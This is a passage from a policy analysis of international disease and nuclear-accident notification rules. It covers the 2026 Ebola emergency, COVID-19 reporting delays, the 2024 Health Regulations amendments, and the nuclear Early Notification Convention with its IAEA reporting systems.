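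The Committee met for the third time on 17 November. Tedros kept the emergency in place the next day and updated the recommendations on 25 November. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the new recommendations call for more intensive work in parts of the DRC where transmission is rising. The Committee also wanted faster trials of vaccines and treatments, and worried about infections from unsafe injections in clinics.

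WHO's advice on travellers has become more cautious. In May, WHO considered entry screening unnecessary outside the affected region. In November, it recommended targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed, but still opposed unnecessary interference with flights.

The outbreak grew much larger after the declaration. A later WHO risk assessment (2026) gives the August figures, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives those for November.

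| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | 4 |
| 21 May | 63 | 4 |
| 13 August | 4,566 | 2,128 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |

Some of the early rise reflects better testing, as laboratories confirmed infections that were already there. But WHO also found that the outbreak had spread from three health zones in mid-May to 68 in eight provinces by November. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients never reached care.

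Uganda had a very different outcome under the same declaration. It had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and the Committee praised its rapid control of the disease. But Uganda began with two imported cases and the DRC with an established epidemic in a war zone, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two governments. By November, WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in the DRC since the declaration, a danger its recommendations could not remove. WHO's August assessment also listed funding gaps among the obstacles, so three months of emergency status had not brought in enough money.

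### A higher alarm, but no lower one

The 2024 amendments added a level above the existing emergency. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what health systems in those countries can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
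- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General decides on this level through the same procedure. Tedros ruled it out for the Bundibugyo outbreak in May and again in August. The outbreak has overwhelmed clinics in the eastern DRC, but by November it had spread to only three other countries, Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, so it probably fails the first condition.

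The new level gives WHO few powers beyond those it has in an ordinary emergency. It seems intended mainly to give WHO a stronger word. In 2020 many governments acted only after WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic in March, six weeks after it had formally declared an emergency, even though the term "pandemic" had no legal force under the Regulations. The level may matter more under the separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in 2025 and which relies on the same decision by the Director-General. The eleven states that rejected the 2024 amendments have not accepted the new level, but they would still have to treat such an event as an ordinary international emergency.

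To make the first alarm come sooner, which a higher alert level cannot do, negotiators considered an "early action alert". It would have let WHO issue recommendations about an event that was not yet an international emergency. The United States had proposed a similar intermediate alert in 2022. States rejected the idea and kept a system in which an event either is an emergency or is not.

Critics of that system argue that it makes WHO wait too long. Their best example is the earlier Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC. The government announced it on 1 August 2018, and the Emergency Committee advised three times against declaring a global emergency before supporting a declaration in July 2019, almost a year later. Some members worried that a declaration would lead to border closures and hurt the response. A milder alert could have let WHO call for money and preparation without declaring a global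 emergency.

The 2026 outbreak gives this argument less support, because only three days passed between the laboratory results and the declaration. The more harmful delay came earlier, while patients were infecting others and the provincial laboratory was using the wrong test. WHO could perhaps have issued an early alert after the social media reports of 5 May, but it would have had to describe an unknown disease of unknown extent. It could already warn governments privately about such an event. A better test kit in Ituri would probably have gained more time than another alert level.

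Opponents of a lower alert level reply that ministries might start to ignore alerts if they became frequent. WHO has declared nine emergencies in 17 years. If it had issued early alerts for 5% of the events it substantiated in 2025, there would have been about 20 that year.

A lower alert level could also discourage governments from reporting, if airlines and tourists treated an early alert as a reason to stay away. WHO could avoid this by sending the alert only to governments, but the alert would then closely resemble the notices on the Event Information Site.

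Nobody has tried an earlier, lower-level alert under the Regulations, so there is no direct evidence that it would weaken the effect of an emergency declaration. WHO already grades its risk assessments. On 22 May 2026 it rated the Ebola risk as very high for the DRC, high for the region and low for the world, and these ratings do not seem to have made the emergency declaration less noticeable. A lower-level alert would be most useful in a slow outbreak like that of 2018–2019, when officials had verified the facts but disagreed about whether they were serious enough to declare an emergency. It could do little about an outbreak that a government has not yet confirmed or is unwilling to confirm.

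## How has the health system performed when governments delayed or denied?

The first month of COVID-19 is the best-documented test of the 2005 Regulations. WHO heard about the outbreak almost immediately but spent weeks asking for details that Chinese laboratories and hospitals already had.

### COVID-19: the first week

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause among people linked to a seafood market. The notices leaked onto social media, and a Chinese business news site reported on one of them the next morning.

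WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December by three routes, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). (WHO's Director-General set up the Panel at member states' request to review the pandemic response.) Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media coverage and emailed WHO to ask for more information. WHO's scanning system picked up a machine translation of the article that ProMED had published. That afternoon the Wuhan commission posted a public bulletin describing 27 cases, and WHO's office in China noticed it.

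None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. WHO later revised its published timeline to make clear that its own China office had raised the alert, as the South China Morning Post reported.

WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. China replied on 3 January with details of 44 cases and no deaths. If the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO began with the first request, China missed it by about a day. But the Panel found that WHO made its formal verification request under Article 10 only on 3 January, and China answered it the same day. Michael Ryan, who headed WHO's emergencies programme, later told reporters that China had responded immediately when WHO asked for verification. He was probably right about the formal deadline, but China met it only because WHO made the formal request two days after first asking for information.

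China also had a duty to notify WHO without being asked. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia in a large city was unusual and possibly serious, which is enough to require notification under Annex 2. The national disease control agency sent experts to Wuhan on 31 December. If national officials first learned of the cluster around then, their 48 hours to assess it and 24 hours to notify WHO ended around 3 January, when they briefed WHO. China may have met this deadline too, though doctors in Wuhan had been sending samples to commercial laboratories since late December.

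According to its own timeline, WHO (2020) told a network of partner agencies and laboratories about the cluster on 2 January and mentioned it on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it sent all governments a detailed notice and published its first Disease Outbreak News report. The public heard from WHO a day before most health ministries did, which reverses the order in Article 11. This was probably allowed, because Wuhan had already published the news and WHO had obtained the figures by asking for them. The worldwide notice came five days after the first signal, whereas the first alert in the SARS outbreak took about four months.

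### The genome

The next delay was in releasing the virus's genetic sequence, which other countries needed to develop tests and recognise their own cases. The Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) reconstructed this delay from documents, dozens of interviews and recordings of internal WHO meetings.

A commercial laboratory had pieced together most of the virus's genome by 27 December, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January. On 3 January, China's National Health Commission confidentially ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission. By 5 January, three government laboratories had the full sequence.

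That day a team in Shanghai under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen submitted its own sequence to GenBank, a public database, where it awaited review. Zhang also told the commission that the virus was probably contagious. On 11 January his team published the sequence on a website for virologists, and health authorities temporarily closed his laboratory the next day. The government laboratories released their sequences on 12 January.

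The delay held up confirmation of the first known case abroad. On 8 January, staff at a Thai airport stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever. Thai scientists had sequenced part of her virus by the next day, but had nothing to compare it with until Zhang's team published. WHO announced the case on 13 January. Confirmed international spread is one of the conditions that lets WHO circulate a state's confidential report, so a government that withholds a genome can also delay the evidence that would let WHO share its report.

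Ryan told colleagues that China was providing the minimum that international law required. China may have done less than that, because the duty to keep sending laboratory results after a notification would seem to cover a genome. If the briefing on 3 January counted as a notification, China had to give WHO the sequence about a week before anyone published it. If China was only answering a verification request, it had to give WHO the available information on the status of the event, which is a vaguer duty. The articles that set out these two duties don't mention genetic sequences.

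The Associated Press estimates that about 600 people caught the virus during the week when government laboratories had the full sequence but had not published it. It is unclear how many of these infections earlier publication would have prevented, because laboratories still had to make and distribute tests. Some scientists defended the wait because Chinese researchers had wrongly blamed the bacterium chlamydia for SARS in 2003, and so had reason to check their results this time.

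### Whether the virus spread between people

WHO also lacked data on patients. In the second week of January, Ryan complained that his staff had neither the patients' ages nor a graph of cases over time, two to three weeks into the event. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said the authorities gave his office information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

WHO's public statements were much more positive. In a 12 January notice in *COVID-19* (2020), WHO said it was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigations. It reported no infections among health workers and no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. Two days later the WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove said at a briefing that limited spread between people was possible. Within hours WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of such spread.

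On 20 January the Chinese doctor Zhong Nanshan announced that the virus was spreading between people. A WHO team visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January and learned that more than a dozen doctors and nurses had been infected.

WHO was therefore passing on assurances that it could not check, and health ministries could not tell how little data supported them. The recordings suggest that WHO praised China in public to get more information from it. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press disagreed about this approach. Ali Mokdad, a professor of global health, thought that faster action by China and WHO would have saved lives, but he and others warned that confrontation might have left WHO with no information at all. Adam Kamradt-Scott, who studies WHO, said that the organization had damaged its credibility by continuing to defend China.

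WHO could have given more cautious advice while staying polite to China, and it didn't need China's permission or new data to do so. It recommended precautions for health workers, but the Independent Panel concluded that WHO should have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until the evidence shows otherwise.

### The divided committee

WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 January and could not reach a conclusion. It met again the next day, when China sealed off Wuhan, and its members were evenly split. Some thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. Tedros followed the Committee's advice and did not declare an emergency.

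Tedros flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and reconvened the Committee after his return. On 30 January the Committee advised that the outbreak now qualified as an emergency, and Tedros declared one. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and eight of those patients, in four countries, had caught the virus from someone outside China.

The Panel believes that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the indecision delayed the declaration by about eight days. The delay might have mattered little, because most governments did not act forcefully even after the declaration. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It suggests that many governments did not appreciate the threat, and that others thought it cheaper to wait than to act.

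### How the investigations differ

The Associated Press and the Panel agree on most dates but blame different things for the slow response. The AP focuses on Chinese officials who withheld information. China's foreign ministry called the AP's report totally untrue, according to a Reuters story relayed by KFF, a health policy organisation.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response was more critical of the system. Its *Second report on progress* (January 2021) drew on almost 100 interviews, as well as documents and submissions from governments. The Panel found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. In its main report, published that May, the Panel praised WHO's speed in sending the first alert but described the Regulations as a "conservative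 instrument" that slows action. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the report's verdict that the alert system was "too slow—and too meek".

These accounts are compatible because the deadlines cover the first reply much more strictly than the information that should follow. China could meet most of them and still leave WHO without the facts it needed. But the two accounts suggest different remedies. The Panel wanted WHO to have more freedom to publish, while the recordings show that WHO often had little to publish. More freedom would have helped most with what WHO did know, such as how many of its questions China had not answered.

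### Tanzania in 2019 and 2025

WHO had used that kind of publicity a few months earlier. In September 2019 it heard that a woman had died of suspected Ebola in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, and then received unofficial reports that she had tested positive and that other people were ill. The government told WHO that there was no Ebola in the country but declined to have an outside laboratory confirm its results. On 21 September WHO published a notice listing the information it had not received, including clinical data and the results of the investigation.

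WHO did not claim that Tanzania had Ebola. No confirmed outbreak followed, and the government may have been right. But other countries could now see that it had not let WHO examine the evidence behind its denial, and Britain and the United States mentioned the unexplained illness in their travel advice.

The Associated Press reported that Ryan raised this case in an internal meeting in January 2020 and told colleagues that WHO had to be consistent. WHO nevertheless kept praising China. WHO depends on both governments' cooperation, but a public dispute with China would have been politically riskier, and China was at least supplying some information.

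Tanzania denied an outbreak again in January 2025. On 10 January WHO heard from sources in the country about suspected cases of Marburg virus disease, a relative of Ebola, in the north-western Kagera region. Four days later it published a notice reporting nine suspected cases, eight of them fatal. Tanzania's health minister replied that laboratory tests had found no Marburg. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, with Tedros beside her, confirmed a case.

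WHO had no laboratory result of its own when it warned the public, six days before the government admitted the outbreak. A false alarm would have hurt Tanzania's tourist industry and made other governments less willing to talk to WHO. The risk was justified because eight people had died from a possible haemorrhagic fever.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

A global alert can come slowly even after a government reports an outbreak. Guinea told WHO in March 2014 that it had an Ebola outbreak, which had probably begun the previous December. By the end of March, Liberia also had cases. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control.

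WHO first convened an Emergency Committee in August, and Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 8 August. By then the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and over 900 deaths. Internal emails that journalists later obtained show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies.

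The governments' early reluctance to admit the scale of the Ebola outbreak did not help, but in the summer of 2014 WHO already had enough evidence of international spread to declare an international public health emergency, and it hesitated to do so.

### Are outbreaks coming to light sooner?

WHO has long said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. That fits the cases above, but it does not prove that governments were hiding the outbreaks that unofficial sources reported first, because a ministry may need days to confirm a rumour that a journalist can publish in an hour.

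*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of how quickly outbreaks are discovered and made public. It used WHO's Disease Outbreak News from 1996 to 2009 to estimate when each outbreak began, when it was first recognised, and when the public first heard of it. The median time from start to discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009, and the time from start to public report fell from about 40 days to 19.

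This large improvement is hard to attribute to the Regulations. They took effect only in 2007, when most of the period was over, and internet access spread widely during the same years. The sample also leaves out outbreaks that governments successfully hid and those that WHO chose not to publish.

Reporting delays can shorten because governments get better at finding outbreaks or because they become more willing to report them, and the length of the delay does not show which. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, the plan for a study of why reports come late, treats the ability to find outbreaks and the willingness to report them as separate requirements. With COVID-19, for example, Chinese scientists sequenced the new virus in days, a task that had taken months during SARS, but their government did not let them publish the result.

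### The penalty for reporting

Travel restrictions were far more common in the COVID-19 pandemic than in the H1N1 and West African Ebola outbreaks, when about a quarter of countries ignored WHO's advice. When WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed them, according to International Organization for Migration figures in *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. These restrictions affected 93% of the world's population.

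That total may include countries whose restrictions were lawful, because the Regulations allow states to go beyond WHO's advice under certain conditions. Scholars disagree about whether indiscriminate border closures broke the Regulations. By late March the virus was also spreading in most of these countries, so the restrictions no longer singled out those that had reported first.

South Africa is a better example of a country penalized for openness. In November 2021 its scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present elsewhere. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing.

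It is hard to show that countries that report outbreaks promptly fare worse than those that report late. Other countries impose restrictions when they learn of an outbreak, whether or not the government reported it. The prospect of restrictions therefore deters reporting mainly where a government believes it can keep the outbreak secret, at least until the tourist season ends.

Protecting governments that report also conflicts with protecting everyone else. The Independent Panel complained that the Regulations emphasize what countries should not do more than what they should. It found that countries which acted early and comprehensively against COVID-19 did much better than those that waited. One of its examples of success was New Zealand, which closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020. If ministers believe that closing borders early saves lives, a promise to spare the reporting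 country will not restrain them for long. A promise of compensation or medical help for countries that report early might be more credible, because it does not require other governments to accept a risk to their own populations.

### What reformers asked for

In its main report of May 2021, the Independent Panel called for WHO to have explicit authority to immediately publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential, without a government's prior approval. It also called for WHO's investigators to have access to outbreak sites at short notice.

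The United States proposed a broad set of amendments in January 2022. They would have removed WHO's duty to consult a government before acting on an unofficial report and given the government 48 hours to accept WHO's offer of help. After that, silence would have counted as a refusal, and WHO would have had to share what it knew with other governments immediately if the risk was large enough.

The World Health Assembly could not agree on these changes in May 2022. It adopted only procedural ones, which cut the time before future amendments take effect from 24 months to 12 and the period for rejecting them from 18 months to 10. It then opened the Regulations to proposals from all members and received more than 300. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) presents the proposed amendments alongside technical recommendations from an expert committee.

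The table compares these demands with the 2024 amendments, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces with the changes marked.

| Issue | Proposal | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation before WHO acts on an unofficial report | United States: remove the duty | Duty kept |
| Time for a government to accept WHO's offer of help | United States: 48 hours | No deadline |
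| Warning other governments after a refusal | United States: WHO must do so at once if the risk is large | WHO should do so if the risk is large, taking the state's views into account |
| Publication without a government's approval | Independent Panel: explicit authority for WHO | No new authority |
| Access to outbreak sites | Independent Panel: at short notice | Only with the state's consent |

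The 48-hour limit was probably the most useful item on this list. Under the current text, a ministry that says it is "considering" WHO's offer has not clearly declined it, so WHO officials must decide when waiting longer is pointless. A fixed limit would have spared them that decision and made the warning seem less like an accusation.

Unlimited freedom for WHO to publish would have helped in a case like Tanzania's, but it is harder to defend because governments may stop sharing their first uncertain findings if they expect WHO to publish them. The US package avoided some of this problem because most of it concerned governments that did not cooperate.

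The governments that negotiated the text and adopted it by consensus were the same ones that would have lost control over news of their own outbreaks. Many developing countries cared more about access to vaccines and medicines in an emergency. They won several provisions on this, though these create few firm duties.

The reforms did not strengthen enforcement either. The United States and the European Union wanted a body to examine whether states comply. African countries wanted one that would help states carry out the rules, and the final design is closer to their proposal. The new committee can discuss problems and share experience, but it cannot punish a government that ignores a verification request. It also has little to offer a government that answers promptly and loses trade as a result.

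### Rejections and the US withdrawal

Eleven states rejected even these modest changes by the deadline of 19 July 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected on political grounds, mainly that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty.

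Munoz Tellez (2025), in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, calls the rejections misguided because the amendments give WHO no enforcement power and leave its recommendations non-binding. The text of the amendments supports that description. The US rejection is especially odd because the previous administration asked in 2022 for much stronger verification rules than those the US refused in 2025.

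The United States later left WHO, which makes it unclear whether the country still has even the older duties to notify WHO and answer its verification requests.

These duties may survive withdrawal from WHO, because the Regulations bind "States Parties", which can include countries outside WHO. The Regulations also let a non-member that has joined them withdraw with six months' notice, which suggests that leaving WHO and leaving the Regulations are separate acts. The opposing argument is that the United States became a party through its WHO membership, and WHO's constitution makes regulations binding on "Members". The withdrawal clause, on this view, was written for states that joined the Regulations from outside. Neither the Regulations nor the constitution settles the question, and no court is likely to do so soon.

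If the United States is no longer a party, it loses protections along with its duties. WHO could still learn of an American outbreak from the press or a doctor, but it would not have to consult the US government first, because Article 9 requires this only for States Parties. The limits on sharing what a government has reported also protect only States Parties. WHO would therefore be freer to announce an outbreak in the United States than one in a State Party such as Tanzania. The United States might also lose its right to the confidential notices that WHO sends to other governments.

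## What must a state report after a nuclear accident, and who sees it?

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is much shorter than the International Health Regulations and requires less of everyone involved. Governments wrote it after the Soviet Union kept silent about Chernobyl for almost three days.

### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The fire that followed sent radioactive material high into the air for about ten days. On the afternoon of 27 April, the authorities bused nearly 50,000 people out of Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Soviet officials knew by then at the latest that the release was serious, but they did not warn other governments.

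On the morning of 28 April, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most of the staff home. They found no leak, and monitoring stations elsewhere in Sweden also measured raised radioactivity, so Swedish experts used wind data to trace the source to the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, officials said they knew of no accident. At about nine that evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences saying that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor, that the victims were getting help and that the government had set up a commission. The statement did not say when the accident had happened or that radioactivity had escaped.

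The silence delayed other countries' response. Poland found out from its own measurements and began handing out iodine on 29 April, eventually to more than ten million children. Iodine keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, but it works best if people take it before the radioactive cloud arrives or within a few hours afterwards. If Moscow had called on 26 April, Poland could have started in time.

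Before the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA had non-binding guidelines on which events to report and how to exchange information about a release that crosses a border. Szasz's *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2017), the online edition of a note that accompanied the 1986 treaty, dates them to 1983 and 1984. After the accident, the leaders of the large Western economies called for a binding agreement, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev also proposed a warning system. Government experts drafted the treaty in Vienna in about four weeks that summer.

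The IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). By comparison, the new health rules took effect four years after SARS. The nuclear negotiators could probably move so fast because they left some of the hardest questions open, including how large a release must be before a state has to report it.

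### Which accidents a state must report

The Convention has 17 articles, which the Irish Statute Book's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reproduces in full. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities it covers:

- any nuclear reactor, "wherever located";
- plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel;
- sites that manage radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste;
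- radioactive materials used in farming, industry, medicine and research, including their manufacture, transport and disposal;
- radioactive materials that power spacecraft.

The words "wherever located" extend the Convention to reactors on submarines and satellites. Negotiators had the recent example of a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board, which broke up over northern Canada in 1978. The Convention also makes a state responsible for reporting accidents at companies under its jurisdiction, so a government cannot leave reporting to the companies.

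Most accidents at these facilities still fall outside the duty to report. A state must report an accident only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and be large enough that it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Because a likely release is enough, a government may have to give warning while the reactor building is still intact.

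The Convention does not define "radiological safety significance" by a dose or a quantity of material. The state that has the accident makes the first judgment, usually with poor information and good reasons to hope for the best. Without a numerical threshold to check against, an official whose reactor has lost its cooling can persuade herself that the containment will hold.

Whether an accident meets the threshold also depends on where it happens. Belgium's Doel plant is only a few kilometres from the Dutch border, so a release there could require notification when the same release in central Siberia would not. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, but the accident did not meet the threshold because it posed no significant danger to another country.

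Hospitals elsewhere had similar machines, and their regulators could have learned much from the Goiânia accident. But the Convention is meant to protect people in the path of a release rather than spread lessons, and it does not require states to report near misses. For power plants, the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate, restricted-access database where regulators share lessons from operating problems.

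A 1987 European Community rule has a clearer trigger. A member state must notify the European Commission and its neighbours when it decides on widespread measures to protect its own population in a radiological emergency. Such a decision, for example telling a town to stay indoors, is hard to deny, whereas a government can argue for days about whether a release matters to another country. But the warning may come later, because the government must first decide to act at home.

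The Convention's list does not include nuclear weapons, so it covers a submarine's reactor but not its warheads. Under Article 3, states "may notify" accidents outside the list or below the threshold, but they do not have to. According to Szasz, all five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) said in 1986 that they would voluntarily apply the Convention to all their nuclear activities, which would include accidents with weapons. These are political promises about the accidents that governments have most reason to keep secret, and they do not cover other states that have acquired nuclear weapons.

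### What the report must contain

The state must first notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the release may physically affect. It must report the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must do this "forthwith", which is stricter than the 24 hours in the health rules, but outsiders would find it harder to show that a government was late.

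The state must then "promptly" supply technical details to the same recipients. Article 5 requires it to identify the facility and give the accident's known or assumed cause and likely course. It must describe the release, including its quantity, composition and "effective height". The height matters because material that a fire lifts a kilometre into the air travels much farther than material that leaks out near the ground. The state must also provide weather and water-flow forecasts, radiation measurements, its prediction of how the release will develop, and the measures it has taken or planned outside the site.

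A neighbouring government can use these details to work out when the cloud will arrive and whether to hand out iodine or keep cattle indoors. The protective measures also help it judge how serious the release is. If the state with the accident is evacuating everyone within 30 kilometres, its neighbours will doubt a claim that the release is minor.

The state must report only the data "as then available" to it. This is reasonable in the first hours, when instruments may have failed, and a government cannot use missing data as an excuse for sending nothing. But the Convention does not require the state to take particular measurements, so a state that measures less has less to report. The state must also send further information at "appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends.

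To receive this information, each party must name a contact point that is available around the clock, like the focal points under the health rules. The Convention does little about detection. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities and borders a nuclear state outside the Convention can ask the IAEA to study whether it could set up a radiation monitoring system. The IAEA must carry out the study but does not have to pay for the equipment.

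### What the IAEA passes on

The Convention requires the IAEA to forward the basic notification to many more governments than those the accident may affect. The IAEA doesn't have to send a government the technical details unless that government asks for them.

| Information | Recipients under the Convention | Recipients through the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Basic notification: nature, time and place | States that the release may affect, and the IAEA | All parties, all IAEA member states, any other state that the release may affect, and relevant international organisations |
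| Technical details | States that the release may affect, and the IAEA | Any party, IAEA member state or relevant international organisation that asks |

The IAEA must forward the basic notification "forthwith". The Convention has no provision for the reporting state to object or for the IAEA to judge whether the accident is serious enough. A government that wants to hide an accident from the rest of the world therefore has to hide it from the IAEA too.

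Article 5's confidentiality clause applies only to the technical details, which governments may otherwise use without restriction. It does not define confidence or limit a state's reasons for requesting it. The clause restricts how recipients may use the details, but the IAEA's duty to supply them on request has no exception for confidential material. The most natural reading is that other governments can still obtain confidential details but must keep them to themselves, though a cautious IAEA official might ask the reporting state before sharing them.

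The health rules have the opposite default, because WHO must generally withhold a state's notification at first. That restriction can end, for example when the disease spreads abroad. But nothing in the nuclear Convention ends the confidentiality of technical details, even if the radioactive cloud has reached another country. A state could use the confidentiality clause to hide the cause of an accident for years.

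### The restricted exchange system

National authorities exchange these reports mainly through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website that the IAEA runs around the clock. An official submits a standard form online, and the system alerts the IAEA. When the report appears on the site, the system alerts the other users. The IAEA still accepts reports by telephone, fax and email. Countries can also use USIE to ask for help if an emergency is too large for them.

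Only officials designated by member states and international organisations can log in to USIE, the IAEA's emergency communication system. The IAEA encrypts what they exchange and requires two-factor authentication. USIE has more than 1,400 users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. WHO's Event Information Site reaches a similarly small group of officials.

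Governments also use USIE for emergencies outside the Convention that involve security, such as the theft of nuclear material, which a separate treaty covers. Strict access controls make particular sense for these reports, because a description of how thieves got into a storage site could help others do the same.

The IAEA has also tried to save time by making national systems compatible with its own. According to its *Emergency notification and reporting*, a common data format lets countries connect their systems to exchange radiation measurements, details of a release and the condition of a plant. Without it, officials might have to retype this data during an emergency. Users can practise on separate exercise and training sites, which helps because many will never have to report a real accident.

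### What the public learns

The Convention requires a state to tell other states and the IAEA. It does not require the state, the IAEA or the governments that receive the warning to tell the public, so a government could comply fully without informing the people next to the plant.

Other laws partly fill this gap. European Union law, for example, requires member states to inform without delay the people affected by a radiological emergency. These duties vary by country, and people in a neighbouring state depend on what their own government chooses to pass on.

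The IAEA also issues public statements, which the Convention allows except for technical details that a state supplied in confidence. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, IAEA member states approved an action plan that asks the agency's staff to give governments and the public clear and timely information in a nuclear emergency. The plan is not a treaty, and the IAEA can report only what it knows. The agency has published more than 300 updates on nuclear safety in Ukraine since Russia's invasion in 2022. These have been unusually detailed because its experts have been stationed at the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, where they can work only with the consent of the governments involved.

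The public is more likely to have heard of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7, and events with no safety significance get a 0. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*.

| Level | Name | Example |
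|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank near Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura fuel plant, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at the Vandellòs plant, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Electrical failure at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
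| 1 | Anomaly | Theft of a weak radioactive source |

The rating reflects the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and how far the safety measures failed. A near miss can therefore get a rating even if no radioactive material escapes, as at Forsmark in 2006, when two of the four backup diesel generators did not start. The scale covers many events that the Convention leaves out, but it excludes military activities and harm to patients from medical treatment.

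The state where the event happened chooses the rating, and the IAEA cannot impose one. According to the IAEA's *The INES Scale*, each state decides "whether, when and how" to communicate the significance of an event. On the same page, the IAEA warns against using the ratings to compare countries, because some do not apply the whole scale. A country with many published incidents may simply be more open than its neighbours.

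The scale is also too slow to serve as an alarm. States rate events afterwards, based on what happened or could have happened, and the IAEA says nobody should use the ratings to decide on emergency measures. The scale leaves out the weather and the number of people nearby, so a level 4 accident outside a large city might call for a faster response than a level 5 accident in a desert.

The IAEA encourages states to share events rated level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest, on a public website called the Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS). Officials enter their ratings in USIE, which is restricted, and information from there appears on NEWS, but each state decides whether to submit a rating. Almost 80 member states have appointed officers for the scale, far fewer than have access to USIE. NEWS lists only events from the past 12 months.

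Some regulators have made firmer commitments. The US regulator, the NRC, has promised to send the IAEA a rating for any American event that meets these criteria. It does not require plant operators to rate events themselves, which removes their temptation to choose a low rating. However, a regulator may also prefer a low rating for an accident it failed to prevent.

### Where the health rules go further

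The nuclear Convention differs most from the health rules when a government says nothing. It has no rule on unofficial reports, and the IAEA's duty to warn begins when the state with the accident notifies it. If the Convention had been in force in April 1986 and Sweden had told the IAEA about the readings at Forsmark, the Convention would have neither required nor forbidden the IAEA to investigate them or send them to other governments. The IAEA can ask governments about unusual measurements, but it has no procedure for this like the one in Article 9 of the health rules.

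The IAEA also has no power under the Convention to demand an answer, whereas governments must respond to WHO's verification requests. Article 6 of the nuclear Convention gives only affected states that are parties a right to ask questions, and the state they ask must respond only "as far as is reasonably practicable". This duty applies to a state "providing information", so a government that has never admitted an accident could argue that it owes no answers.

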